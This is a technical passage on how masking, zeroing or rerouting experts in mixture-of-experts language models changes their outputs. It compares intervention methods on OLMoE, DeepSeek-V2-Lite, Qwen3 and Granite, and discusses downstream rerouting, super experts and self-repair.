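The number written does affect the common scale of the weights when the router uses raw probabilities, as the table's second column shows. With the lowest-logit rule, each masked expert leaves an exponential as large as the layer's smallest one in the denominator. If m experts are masked and p_min is the lowest probability before masking, the inflation factor becomes

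1 / (1 − P + m p_min)

which is 2.15 in the example, against 2.29 for minus infinity. The SteerMoE margin of 0.01 hardly changes this.

When only one expert among 64 is masked, the choice between the lowest logit and minus infinity makes little difference, because p_min cannot exceed 1/64 and is often far smaller. Fayyaz and colleagues report that log-softmax scores usually lie between −15 and 0, and a score of −15 corresponds to a probability of three in ten million. The difference grows when the mask covers many experts and the router spreads its probability evenly, because the small probabilities left on the masked experts add up. If the router is perfectly uniform and half its experts are masked, m p_min equals P, so the lowest-logit rule doesn't inflate the surviving experts' weights, while minus infinity doubles them. Two experiments on OLMoE that mask the same experts but use different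 floors can therefore give the surviving experts different weights. Papers that mask many experts in such a model should state the floor.

### When the side effects are large

Lasby and colleagues expect the substitution error to dominate, on the grounds that renormalization only scales the surviving experts' outputs without changing their direction. Tseng and colleagues also treat the reweighting as typically small and minimize only the substitution error. Both pruning methods select experts with small gate-weighted outputs, so it is reasonable to expect small side effects there. Ablations, however, tend to target experts with high router scores on the text in question. Scaling a surviving expert's output also changes the direction of the sum when the experts' outputs differ, even though that expert's own output keeps its direction.

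The reweighting is largest when e has a dominant gate weight and r a much smaller one. This is most likely in models with few, large experts and few slots. The reweighting is milder in models with many small experts. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) reports router probabilities for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts per layer. On average, the top expert has a probability of 0.046, the top 8 together 0.182, and the top 32 together 0.380. After renormalization over the selected 8, the top expert has about a quarter of the gate weight.

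These averages also bound the effect of masking that expert. The ninth-ranked expert, which would replace it, must have a probability between 0.008 (the mean for ranks 9 to 32) and 0.019 (the mean for ranks 2 to 8). The weights of the seven experts that stay selected would rise by between 17 and 26 percent, compared with 131 percent for expert 2 in the five-expert layer. This range is for one token with average probabilities, and the rise will be larger for tokens on which a single expert dominates.

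When e barely makes the top k in a renormalizing router, masking it hardly changes the weights of the other selected experts, but the replacement gets nearly all the weight e had, so the experiment swaps one expert for another. A low gate weight therefore makes the side effects small in absolute terms, but not relative to the lost contribution.

Masking many experts makes both effects more common. Ali and colleagues removed 25, 50 and 75 percent of Moonlight's routed experts, using a score meant to find the expendable ones. In 55, 97 and 100 percent of cases, the original selection included at least one removed expert. The new selection's total score was on average 0.96, 0.71 and 0.42 of the original total. At those averages, the surviving experts' weights are about 1.04, 1.4 and 2.4 times their original values. If the mask removes every expert originally selected for a token, the layer's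 routed output comes entirely from replacements.

The effect of masking several experts also isn't the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. Expert 3 replaces expert 1 or expert 2 when only one of them is masked, but it can fill only one slot, so masking both also brings in expert 4.

How much the replacement matters also depends on what it computes. If y_r resembled y_e, the first two terms would partly cancel and the ablation would understate what e contributes. If it is very different, the layer receives an output it would not normally have had for that token. Lasby and colleagues bound the length of the two terms together by

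g_e (‖y_e‖ + ‖y_r‖)

where ‖y‖ is the length of a vector. The bound is reached only when the two outputs point in opposite directions and r enters with as much weight as e lost. It relies on r having no more weight than e had, which holds for a renormalizing softmax router but can fail when inflation enlarges r's weight.

Experts seem rarely to resemble each other closely. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight with half the experts removed, Ali and colleagues tested whether they could predict each removed expert's output by rescaling and shifting each coordinate of a remaining expert's output. They counted a match if the prediction explained more than 40 percent of the variance on held-out tokens. In each model, at most 3 of the 832 removed experts had a match. This test would miss experts that are similar only in the few directions that matter for a task.

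In a renormalizing router, the three terms can be regrouped to show what the comparison is sensitive to. The survivors keep their proportions to one another, so they act as a single expert whose output s is their weighted average. The change in the output is then

o' − o = g'_r (y_r − s) − g_e (y_e − s)

Masking expert e changes the layer's output only to the extent that y_e differs from s, the average output of the experts selected alongside it. The remaining experts' extra weight makes up for whatever y_e has in common with s. An expert can therefore supply a large part of the layer's output and still show little effect when masked. Setting its output to zero without changing the other weights would remove g_e y_e in full.

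## Comparing masking with other ways of removing an expert

Router masking removes an expert, substitutes another and changes the routing weights of the surviving experts. Other interventions leave out the substitution, the reweighting or both, or put something other than an expert in the removed expert's place. Two studies from November 2026 applied several of these interventions to the same sets of experts, and the damage to the model depended heavily on the intervention.

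### How the alternatives work

Expert zeroing keeps the original selection and gate weights but sets the target's output y_e to zero, so the layer's output loses exactly g_e y_e. No other expert replaces the target, so the total gate weight on the experts that still contribute falls by g_e.

Survivor renormalization also leaves the slot empty, but it divides the remaining gate weights by their sum so that they add up to one.

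Keep-scale rerouting fills the slot with a replacement expert, as masking does, but takes the gate weights from the softmax over all experts, including the disabled ones. In a raw-probability router, the surviving experts' weights therefore stay the same, and the replacement's weight is its own, lower probability. In a renormalizing router, the weights depend on the divisor. Ali and colleagues divide by the total probability of the originally selected experts, which leaves the surviving experts' weights unchanged. Cheng and colleagues skip the division, which makes those weights smaller.

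It is also possible to fill the slot with an imitation of the missing expert. The simplest imitation is the expert's mean output μ_e, averaged over a sample of tokens that the router sent to it. The layer then loses only g_e (y_e − μ_e), so whatever the expert adds to every token stays in place. Ali and colleagues take this method from MoNE, a pruning technique. They also propose a fitted map, which predicts the expert's output from its input h:

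μ_e + U V (h − h_mean)

The matrix V reduces the input to a few numbers (32 in most runs), and U expands them into an output vector. Ali and colleagues fit both matrices by regression on tokens that the router sent to the expert. When this linear map replaces the expert, the layer loses only the part of the expert's output that the map fails to predict.

The table describes one token at the first affected layer.

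| Intervention | Selection | What fills the slot | Surviving experts' weights | Change in the layer's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Router masking | New top k | Replacement expert | Recomputed | Lost contribution, replacement and reweighting |
| Expert zeroing | Original | Nothing | Unchanged | Lost contribution |
| Survivor renormalization | Original | Nothing | Rescaled to sum to one | Lost contribution and reweighting |
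| Keep-scale rerouting, raw-probability router | New top k | Replacement expert | Unchanged | Lost contribution and replacement |
| Mean output | Original | μ_e | Unchanged | Lost contribution, except its average |
| Fitted map | Original | Linear prediction of y_e | Unchanged | The part of the lost contribution that the map misses |

In the five-expert layer from the previous section, with a raw-probability router, masking expert 1 gives experts 2 and 3 weights of 0.474 and 0.287. Keep-scale rerouting selects the same two experts but gives them weights of 0.207 and 0.126. Zeroing leaves only expert 2, with a weight of 0.207, and survivor renormalization raises that weight to 1.

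Replacing an expert's output with its mean may differ little from zeroing it. When Ali and colleagues removed half of OLMoE's experts, substituting their mean outputs reduced the total squared error in the layer outputs by only 12 percent, while substituting a small fitted linear map reduced it by 36 percent. Most of what these experts contributed therefore varied from token to token in ways that the linear map could not capture.

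### Four interventions on the same experts

Cheng and colleagues compared masking, zeroing, survivor renormalization and keep-scale rerouting on five instruction-tuned models. For their main comparison, they ranked the experts in each layer by activation on a sample of general web text and disabled the least active ones. Every intervention on a given model disabled the same experts.

They predicted the worst intervention for each model from the sum of the gate weights. Write m for this sum in the intact layer and m_D for the part that belonged to disabled experts. Zeroing lowers the sum to m − m_D. Survivor renormalization then multiplies every remaining weight by

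1 / (m − m_D)

In a raw-probability router, survivor renormalization raises the total of the routing weights to one, a level the layer never had in training. Cheng and colleagues therefore expected it to do the most damage in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

A renormalizing router already makes the selected experts' weights sum to one, so the risk is instead that their contribution becomes too small. Without the normalization step, keep-scale rerouting multiplies each surviving expert's weight by the selected experts' original total probability, which is less than one. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that normalizing enlarges the experts' contribution about 5.5 times in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so omitting it would shrink the contribution by the same factor. Cheng and colleagues expected this version of keep-scale rerouting to be the worst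 for Qwen3 and for IBM's Granite models.

Both predictions held at every proportion they tested with these sets. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 with half of the experts disabled.

| Model | Gate rule | Intact | Expert zeroing | Router masking | Keep-scale rerouting | Survivor renormalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | Raw probabilities | 10.89 | 798.58 | 232.77 | 352.42 | 16,072.70 |
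| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Raw probabilities | 9.00 | 17.21 | 45.20 | 16.64 | 258,621.64 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | Renormalized | 7.89 | 112.63 | 44.26 | 10,301.60 | 73.98 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | Renormalized | 9.22 | 256.08 | 73.28 | 4,095.87 | 186.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Renormalized | 8.01 | 11.23 | 10.90 | 111.84 | 11.54 |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, zeroing and survivor renormalization disable the same experts and add no replacements. They differ only in the scale of the remaining weights, yet perplexity under one method is 15,027 times that under the other.

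Much of that damage has little to do with missing experts. Cheng and colleagues also ran OLMoE with every expert available and 16 selected per token instead of 8. Its perplexity was 10.75 with raw probabilities and 88.76 with the weights normalized to sum to one. In a router that uses raw probabilities, renormalizing the surviving experts' weights changes their scale even for tokens that lost no expert, so it can do damage even when few experts are disabled. With only an eighth of the experts disabled, perplexity was still 354 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 3,708 on OLMoE.

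### When rerouting helps and when it hurts

Interpretability researchers are most likely to choose between masking and zeroing, and which one does less damage depends on the model. On OLMoE, zeroing gives more than three times the perplexity of masking, so rerouting partly compensates for the missing expert. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, masking gives a perplexity of 45.20 and zeroing 17.21, so rerouting increases the damage. The difference is about one nat per token in each model.

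Keep-scale rerouting helps explain the DeepSeek-V2-Lite result. It chooses replacements by the same rule as masking, yet its perplexity is 16.64, slightly better than zeroing. The replacements therefore did no overall harm at their original probabilities. Masking did harm because it inflates the weights of both the replacements and the surviving experts. On OLMoE, the replacements lowered perplexity from 798.58 under zeroing to 352.42 even without inflated weights, and inflating the weights lowered it further.

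The choice of intervention also affects which abilities seem to depend on the disabled experts. The following accuracies are for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, again with half of its experts disabled. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, MMLU has exam questions with four options, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems that the model must answer in writing.

| Test | Intact | Router masking | Expert zeroing | Keep-scale rerouting |
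| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 83.1 | 56.3 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| WinoGrande | 71.7 | 63.2 | 69.1 | 72.2 |
| MMLU | 58.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| GSM8K | 66.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The model keeps most of its ability to answer yes-or-no questions when these experts are zeroed, but a researcher who only masked them might conclude that the model needs them for this task. MMLU accuracy falls to chance and GSM8K accuracy to nearly zero under all three interventions, so those losses don't depend on which intervention is used.

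The intervention that gives lower perplexity is not always milder on a given task. With half its experts disabled, OLMoE has a much lower perplexity under masking than under zeroing. It also scores higher under masking on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions (43.3 percent against 35.8), but slightly lower on BoolQ and WinoGrande.

Even when two interventions give the same score, the model can fail in different ways. OLMoE solved no GSM8K problems under masking, zeroing or survivor renormalization. In the example that Cheng and colleagues print, the masked model repeated phrases from the question, the zeroed model looped on words such as "that", and the renormalized model stopped after a few irrelevant words. Inferring an expert's function from the style of the errors could therefore mistake an effect of the intervention for an effect of losing the expert.

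### Leaving slots empty in Qwen models

Evidence from Qwen models weighs against rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one after zeroing an expert, even when the router normally renormalizes. In *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation*, Lv, Sheng and colleagues (2026) added 64 experts with zero output to each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained the model on the original model's answers, so that it learned to give about half of its slots to the empty experts. The average score over 11 benchmarks was 73.3 when the real experts kept their weights and 71.6 when those weights were rescaled to sum to one, compared with 74.9 for the original model. Both versions had the same training, so the rescaled version did worse even though it had a chance to adapt.

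*Training-Free Halving* reports a similar result, without retraining, for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B running only the six highest-ranked experts per token instead of eight. Dividing the six experts' probabilities by their own total raised perplexity by 4.08 percent. Dividing them by the total for the original eight, which amounts to zeroing the two lowest-ranked experts, lowered it by 1.61 percent. Zeroing also did better than survivor renormalization in Cheng and colleagues' results for Qwen3, though only slightly (11.23 against 11.54).

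Lv and colleagues suggest that rescaling makes the experts' joint contribution too large. This can happen even when the weights still sum to one, because there is less cancellation when averaging fewer vectors that point in different directions. Suppose eight experts have equal weights and perpendicular outputs of length 1. Their weighted sum has length 0.35. Zeroing four of them reduces the length to 0.25, and rescaling the other four then raises it to 0.5. Neither zeroing alone nor zeroing with rescaling preserves the original length, and the sum of the weights is only a rough guide to it.

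The preference for zeroing doesn't extend to every renormalizing router. On both Granite models, survivor renormalization gave clearly lower perplexity than zeroing.

### The trained-scale rule

Ali and colleagues asked what a layer should compute in place of a pruned expert. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, which each have 64 routed experts per layer, and also tested a fourth router, Granite-3.0-3B. For each model, they chose which experts to prune using MoNE's score, which favours removing experts that the router seldom uses or whose output varies little. They kept that set fixed and changed only the replacement method. The table gives average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests with half of the experts pruned. Guessing would score about 40.5.

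| Model | Intact | Mean output | Fitted map | Keep-scale rerouting | Router masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE | 66.76 | 49.09 | 52.54 | 51.48 | 48.08 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 67.15 | 59.84 | 60.32 | 61.19 | 56.52 |
| Moonlight | 71.48 | 60.24 | 61.61 | 58.38 | 60.06 |
| Granite-3.0-3B | 61.82 | 45.27 | 48.64 | 44.65 | 46.74 |

Keep-scale rerouting outperforms masking on the two raw-probability routers, by 3.39 points on OLMoE and 4.67 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Masking does better on the two routers that normalize their weights, by 1.68 points on Moonlight and 2.08 on Granite. Ali and colleagues call this pattern the trained-scale rule: after pruning, the surviving experts work best at the gate scale the router used in training. By their definition, masking departs from that scale in a raw-probability router because it inflates the weights. After masking, a normalizing router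 still divides the weights by the total for the selected experts, as it did in training.

The evidence is stronger for raw-probability routers, where keep-scale rerouting beat masking at all three pruning levels, by 3.09 to 4.50 points on OLMoE and by 0.79 to 8.47 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On Moonlight and Granite, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable with a quarter of the experts pruned. With three quarters pruned, masking was 1.60 points ahead on Moonlight, but Granite again showed no clear difference and scored close to chance.

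The gate scale can also change which kind of replacement works better. On OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, other experts are better substitutes than the mean output if they keep their original probabilities, but worse if masking inflates their weights.

A replacement expert can hurt performance even when the gate weights stay the same. Ali and colleagues also gave each pruned expert's slot, at its original gate weight, to the remaining expert with the most similar parameters. On all four models, this scored 1.3 to 3.7 points lower than using the pruned expert's mean output, which is a constant vector.

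Some of the accuracy differences come from a shift in the model's preferred answer. On BoolQ, masked DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 17.9 points below the version with mean outputs. After Ali and colleagues adjusted the decision threshold so that the model answered yes and no in the correct proportions, the gap fell to 8.5 points. About half of the gap therefore came from a bias toward one answer, and the rest from a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

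### Mean outputs preserve some abilities and not others

When a quarter of the experts are pruned and replaced with the mean output, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight keep 92 to 97 percent of their original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 5 to 65 percent on GSM8K and 0 to 17 percent on the Python programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. OLMoE's GSM8K score, for example, falls from 45.49 to 2.43. Guessing inflates the multiple-choice percentages somewhat, but the models still keep 79 to 93 percent of their margin above chance on those tests.

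The drop in math performance depended mainly on which experts were removed. When Ali and colleagues used GSM8K training problems instead of general text to choose which experts to prune, all three models kept almost their full GSM8K scores without a quarter of their experts.

On programming tasks, the kind of failure depended on how the experts were removed. When their outputs were replaced with mean outputs, all 500 of Moonlight's MBPP programs contained a syntax error. When the experts were masked, 193 did, and in the example that Ali and colleagues examined closely, the program was valid Python but used a function that doesn't exist. A reader could therefore conclude from the first experiment that these experts supply Python syntax, and from the second that they supply knowledge of its libraries.

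The mean and the map also depend on the text used to compute them. On OLMoE with half of the experts pruned, fitting the mean and the map on GSM8K instead of general text lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points, with the same experts pruned. An ablation that uses mean outputs should therefore specify the text sample. If the sample consists of arithmetic problems, the expert's average contribution on arithmetic stays in the model, which could hide the function under test.

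### Does masking preserve a raw-probability router's scale?

The two studies classify masking differently for routers such as OLMoE's, and both descriptions are accurate. Cheng and colleagues count it as following the training rule, because the layer still uses softmax probabilities without normalizing them over the selected experts. Ali and colleagues count it as a change of scale, because the softmax now covers fewer experts, which makes their probabilities larger.

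Their results on OLMoE also seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found lower perplexity with masking than with keep-scale rerouting, while Ali and colleagues found higher accuracy with keep-scale rerouting than with masking. The table compares the experiments, with the keep-scale figure first in each pair.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Ali and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE checkpoint | September 2024, instruction-tuned | January 2025, base model |
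| Disabled experts | Least active on C4 web text | Lowest MoNE score on Zyda-2 text |
| Perplexity, 25% disabled | 19.61 and 23.60 | 14.34 and no masking figure |
| Perplexity, 50% disabled | 352.42 and 232.77 | 42.20 and 98.03 |
| Accuracy, 25% disabled | No keep-scale figure | 62.65 and 58.15 |
| Accuracy, 50% disabled | No keep-scale figure | 51.48 and 48.08 |

The choice of metric can't fully explain the conflict, because Ali and colleagues also found lower perplexity with keep-scale rerouting. The studies conflict only on OLMoE with half of its experts disabled, where the checkpoints and the disabled sets differ. With 25 percent of OLMoE's experts disabled, Cheng and colleagues found lower perplexity with keep-scale rerouting too, and on DeepSeek-V2-Lite both studies found that it gave better perplexity and accuracy.

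The damage was also much greater in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where keep-scale rerouting multiplied perplexity by 32, compared with 5 in Ali and colleagues' experiment. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity per token, while Ali and colleagues measured it per word. Since a word often contains several tokens, this difference makes the gap look smaller than it is.

One possible explanation is that "scale" can refer to each surviving expert's weight or to the total. Keep-scale rerouting preserves the individual weights, but the total falls when a token loses a heavily weighted expert. In the five-expert layer, removing expert 1 lowers the total from 0.770 to 0.333, whereas masking lowers it only to 0.761. If experts 4 and 5, which the token did not select, are disabled instead, keep-scale rerouting reproduces the intact output exactly, and masking raises the total to 0.860. The better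 method could therefore depend on how much of the selected experts' weight came from the disabled experts, though neither study tested this.

Keep-scale rerouting usually does less damage than masking in these two raw-probability models, with an exception under severe pruning. Knowing that a router uses raw probabilities is enough to rule out survivor renormalization, but not to rank masking against keep-scale rerouting for every set of experts.

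### What applies to masking a few experts

Both studies removed large fractions of each model to save memory, whereas an interpretability test might mask one expert, or a few dozen among thousands. The definitions and algebra apply however many experts are removed. So does the warning about survivor renormalization in raw-probability routers, since renormalization rescales the expert weights even for tokens that never used the target.

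Masking causes much less inflation when few experts are masked, unless one of them dominates the router on the test prompts. Masking half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts raised the loss by one nat more than keep-scale rerouting did, but masking a single expert should not be expected to raise it by a nat.

Replacements are also likely to suit the token better when few experts are missing. Masking one selected expert brings in the next-ranked one, while masking half of all experts can bring in some from far down the ranking. Cheng and colleagues' tests with more slots per token suggest that rank matters. Using OLMoE's 16 highest-ranked experts at their raw probabilities left perplexity almost unchanged, but using all 64 raised it from 10.89 to 34.44.

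Masking experts instead of zeroing them may hardly affect Qwen3-30B-A3B's average loss on general text. With a quarter of the model's experts disabled, perplexity was 8.26 with masking and 8.24 with zeroing. But those experts were the least active on general text, whereas an interpretability test usually targets experts that are especially active on its own prompts. Bandarkar and colleagues masked about 17 such experts at a time and changed more than a third of the model's correct answers. The compression studies don't show how many of those answers zeroing would also have changed.

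The ranking of methods doesn't carry over from pruning to ablation either, because the goals differ. Pruning is meant to keep the model working as if the expert were still there, and a fitted map is good at this because it reproduces part of what the expert did. That is a drawback in an ablation, because the better the map imitates the expert, the less of the expert's function the experiment removes.

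## What changes in later layers and other tokens

The split into a lost contribution, a replacement and a reweighting is exact only at the first masked layer. Every later layer receives a different residual stream, so its router may select different experts even where no mask applies. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mask in the tenth layer can change routing in any of the 38 layers after it. Attention also carries the change to later tokens.

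### When a later selection flips

Take a later layer without a mask. Let h be the vector its router receives in the intact run, and h + δ the vector it receives in the masked run. The router is linear, so expert i's logit changes by w_i · δ, where w_i is that expert's row of the router matrix W. Suppose expert a is the last one the intact router selects and expert b just misses the top k. Expert b overtakes expert a when

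(w_b − w_a) · δ > z_a − z_b

The left side is the change in the difference between the two logits, and the right side is the original gap. Any other unselected expert can also overtake a selected one, but it must close a gap at least as large.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k = 2 and h = (1, 1). The table compares two shifts of equal length.

| Expert | Router row | Intact logit | After δ = (−0.1, 0.1) | After δ = (0.1, 0.1) |
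| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.20 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.8) | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.0) | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.55 |

The first shift moves the difference between experts 3 and 2 by 0.13, which exceeds the gap of 0.10, so expert 3 takes expert 2's slot. The second only lengthens h and leaves the ranking alone. (Models that rescale h to a standard size before the router would not register the second shift at all.)

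At a flip, the two experts have almost the same logit, and so almost the same gate weight, but their outputs may be very different. A tiny δ can therefore cause a sizeable jump in the layer's output, which doesn't happen in a dense feed-forward layer.

### Which changes affect later routers

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) derives a limit on how much two vectors' router logits can differ, based on the distance between the vectors. In five models, similar vectors always had similar logits, and dissimilar vectors sometimes did too. The paper compares different tokens, but the limit also applies to one token with and without a mask. A small change to a token's vector can therefore change which experts are selected only if their logits were nearly tied, while a large change may leave the selection the same.

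The direction of the disturbance matters because a router reads only part of the residual stream. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the stream has 2,048 dimensions and the router has 128 rows, so at most 128 independent directions affect the selection. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the stream into the part the router reads and the remainder, which cannot affect the selection in that layer. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the next layer's top expert from each part. Accuracy was about 35 percent with the part the router reads and about 65 to 75 percent with the remainder. A mask can therefore leave one router's choice unchanged and still alter the choice in the next layer.

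In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each earlier component of a model influences routing. A router's input is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and feed-forward layers, all rescaled together. Each router logit is therefore also a sum, with one term per earlier component. A component that adds the same amount to every expert's logit cannot change the ranking, so they measured each component's influence by the variance of its terms across experts. In the four models they studied, earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually influenced routing more than attention layers did, except in the models' early layers.

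Few individual experts have much effect on later routing. For each of the 64 experts in OLMoE's layer 1 (counting from zero), Li and colleagues removed the expert's term from the logits in layers 5, 10 and 15 and measured how far the selected experts moved in the ranking. Removing expert 9's term moved them much further than removing any other expert's. When they set expert 9's output to zero, layer 4 also lost its unusually strong influence on later routing, which came mainly from that layer's expert 14. They concluded that expert 9 activates expert 14. Ablating expert 9 therefore also disturbs expert 14.

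In OLMoE, swapping the eighth-ranked expert for the ninth, tenth or last hardly changed the pattern of influence between layers. This suggests that masking an expert at the bottom of the top k causes little downstream rerouting, although flipped selections were not counted.

An experimenter can count the routing changes by running the masked and intact models on the same text and comparing which experts are selected at every layer. Rounding can also change the selection when router logits are nearly tied, so comparing two intact runs with different batch sizes provides a baseline. To measure how much of the drop in score depends on downstream rerouting, the experimenter can force the unmasked layers to reuse the intact run's selections and measure the score again.

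### How the change reaches other tokens

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's residual stream. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones to get attention weights, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Masking an expert at one position changes that position's keys and values in later layers. Later tokens therefore receive different values, and their attention weights can shift. Earlier tokens don't change, because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones.

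No attention layer follows the experts in a model's last layer, so masking one of those experts while the model processes the prompt can affect the answer only if the mask applies at the prompt's final position, which produces the first answer token.

Generation adds a feedback loop, because the model processes each token it has written before choosing the next. If it always picks the highest-scoring token, a small change can reverse the order of two close scores and put a different token in the text. From that point the masked and unmasked runs process different texts, and comparing their routing position by position no longer isolates the effect of the mask. Giving both models the same fixed text solves this problem, but does not show whether the masked model would have reached a good answer by itself.

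The scope of the mask determines which of these routes are open.

| Where the mask applies | What it can change |
| --- | --- |
| One prompt position | That token's later layers, and later tokens through attention |
| The whole prompt | The stored keys and values, and the first answer token directly |
| Generation only | The second answer token onwards |

The generation-only mask in the last row takes effect one token late, because the pass over the prompt already produces the scores for the first answer token. The mask therefore has no effect on a multiple-choice test where the model answers with a single letter.

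Tests on prompts alone can also miss experts that matter for generation. Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, choosing the ones the model used most on a single hand-written paragraph. With up to two layers reduced, the loss on prompts rose by less than 10 percent, but the loss rose substantially once they included the model's completions. In those layers, the model had used nearly the same experts to read an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, and the routing diverged only during generation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fixed opening of gpt-oss's reasoning output is responsible. They found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which does not write out its reasoning.

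### Super experts

A few experts have disproportionately large effects on later layers and tokens. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found them in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* while looking for the source of massive activations, which are single values in the residual stream up to 100,000 times larger than the others. They recorded the largest value in each expert's output. A super expert is one whose largest value is in the top 0.5 percent for the model and more than a tenth of the overall maximum, and which is in a layer where massive activations form.

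Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among its 6,144 experts, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3 (counting from zero), where they are numbered 68, 92 and 82. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, compared with 63.5 for the next-highest expert. Mixtral-8x7B has one super expert and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two. DeepSeek-R1 has ten, but five of them are shared experts, which router masking cannot remove. In the three smaller models, the super experts were the same before and after post-training and largely the same across prose, mathematics and code.

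Removing super experts does its damage through attention. The router gives these experts very high scores on the first token of a text, and their outputs create massive activations there. In later layers, that token becomes an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention although it carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common explanation, which is that attention weights must sum to one, so the weight still has to go to some token when no earlier token is relevant.

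Removing all three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by roughly 90 percent. The table shows how the scores changed. The control removed the same number of randomly chosen experts from the same layers.

| Model | Test | Intact | Super experts removed | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average of nine tests | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.21 |
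| Qwen3-30B-A3B | ARC-easy | 79.50 | 76.05 | 79.55 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSM8K | 89.61 | 42.38 | 89.55 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | MATH-500 | 88.00 | 1.40 | 88.00 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | GSM8K | 37.83 | 9.78 | 37.22 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | GSM8K | 57.32 | 24.34 | 57.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 97.60 | 4.00 | 98.00 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the damaged reasoning models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1 could no longer solve the problems, but its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18 (0.44 nats).

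Removing these experts from Qwen3 halves its GSM8K score because attention breaks down throughout the model. The experts produce their extreme outputs at the first token, before the model has read any arithmetic. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake them for arithmetic experts, because removing them barely affects elementary science questions and does far more harm than removing random experts from the same layers. Long answers probably suffer most because each step builds on earlier ones, so the model can still pick the right option on ARC-easy when it can no longer write a solution.

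An expert can produce extreme outputs without being this important. Three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B's last layer also produce them, but removing those three raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, whereas removing the super experts raised it to 59.86.

Su, Li and colleagues skipped super experts after the router had selected them, which is closer to expert zeroing than to router masking. Their results therefore don't show how much a replacement expert would reduce the damage.

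Super experts can have little influence on later routing. When Li and colleagues ranked the experts in each layer by their influence on the next layer's router, one of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's two super experts came 55th of 64.

Usage counts are a poor way to identify super experts, because an expert can be vital at the first token and unused for most of the text. Ali and colleagues traced the failure of frequency-based pruning on DeepSeek-V2-Lite to the loss of a single super expert. Some newer models, including Qwen3-Next, use attention designs that suppress sinks, so they may not be vulnerable in this way. Rarely used experts can also matter for other reasons. In pruning experiments, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, 2026) found that a model adapted to a task through its prompt can depend on such experts in ways that usage counts don't reflect.

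### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, making it look less harmful than the lost contribution would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed attention layers from a dense language model and found that another layer often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same after removing single attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Part of it came from the final normalization step, which rescales what remains in the residual stream, and part from small groups of neurons that had been counteracting the removed head.

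Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this counteraction is already present in the intact model. They asked four dense models whether statements were true, and in each they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the preference for the correct answer. They varied this signal from its normal strength (λ = 1) through removal (λ = 0) to reversal (λ = −1) and measured the contribution E of 81 later components. A straight line described most of them:

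E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 components, and negative for 52 of those. A component with a negative slope counteracts the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, so removing the signal also removes this response. If an expert adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer and a later component responds by subtracting 0.4, ablating the expert lowers the score by only 0.6. That is the correct total effect, but it understates what the expert itself wrote into the residual stream.

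There appears to be no published measurement of self-repair in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model could have an additional form of self-repair, in which the altered residual stream causes a later router to select an expert that supplies what is missing. This repair would change abruptly when the router's selection changed, so a straight line might fit it poorly.

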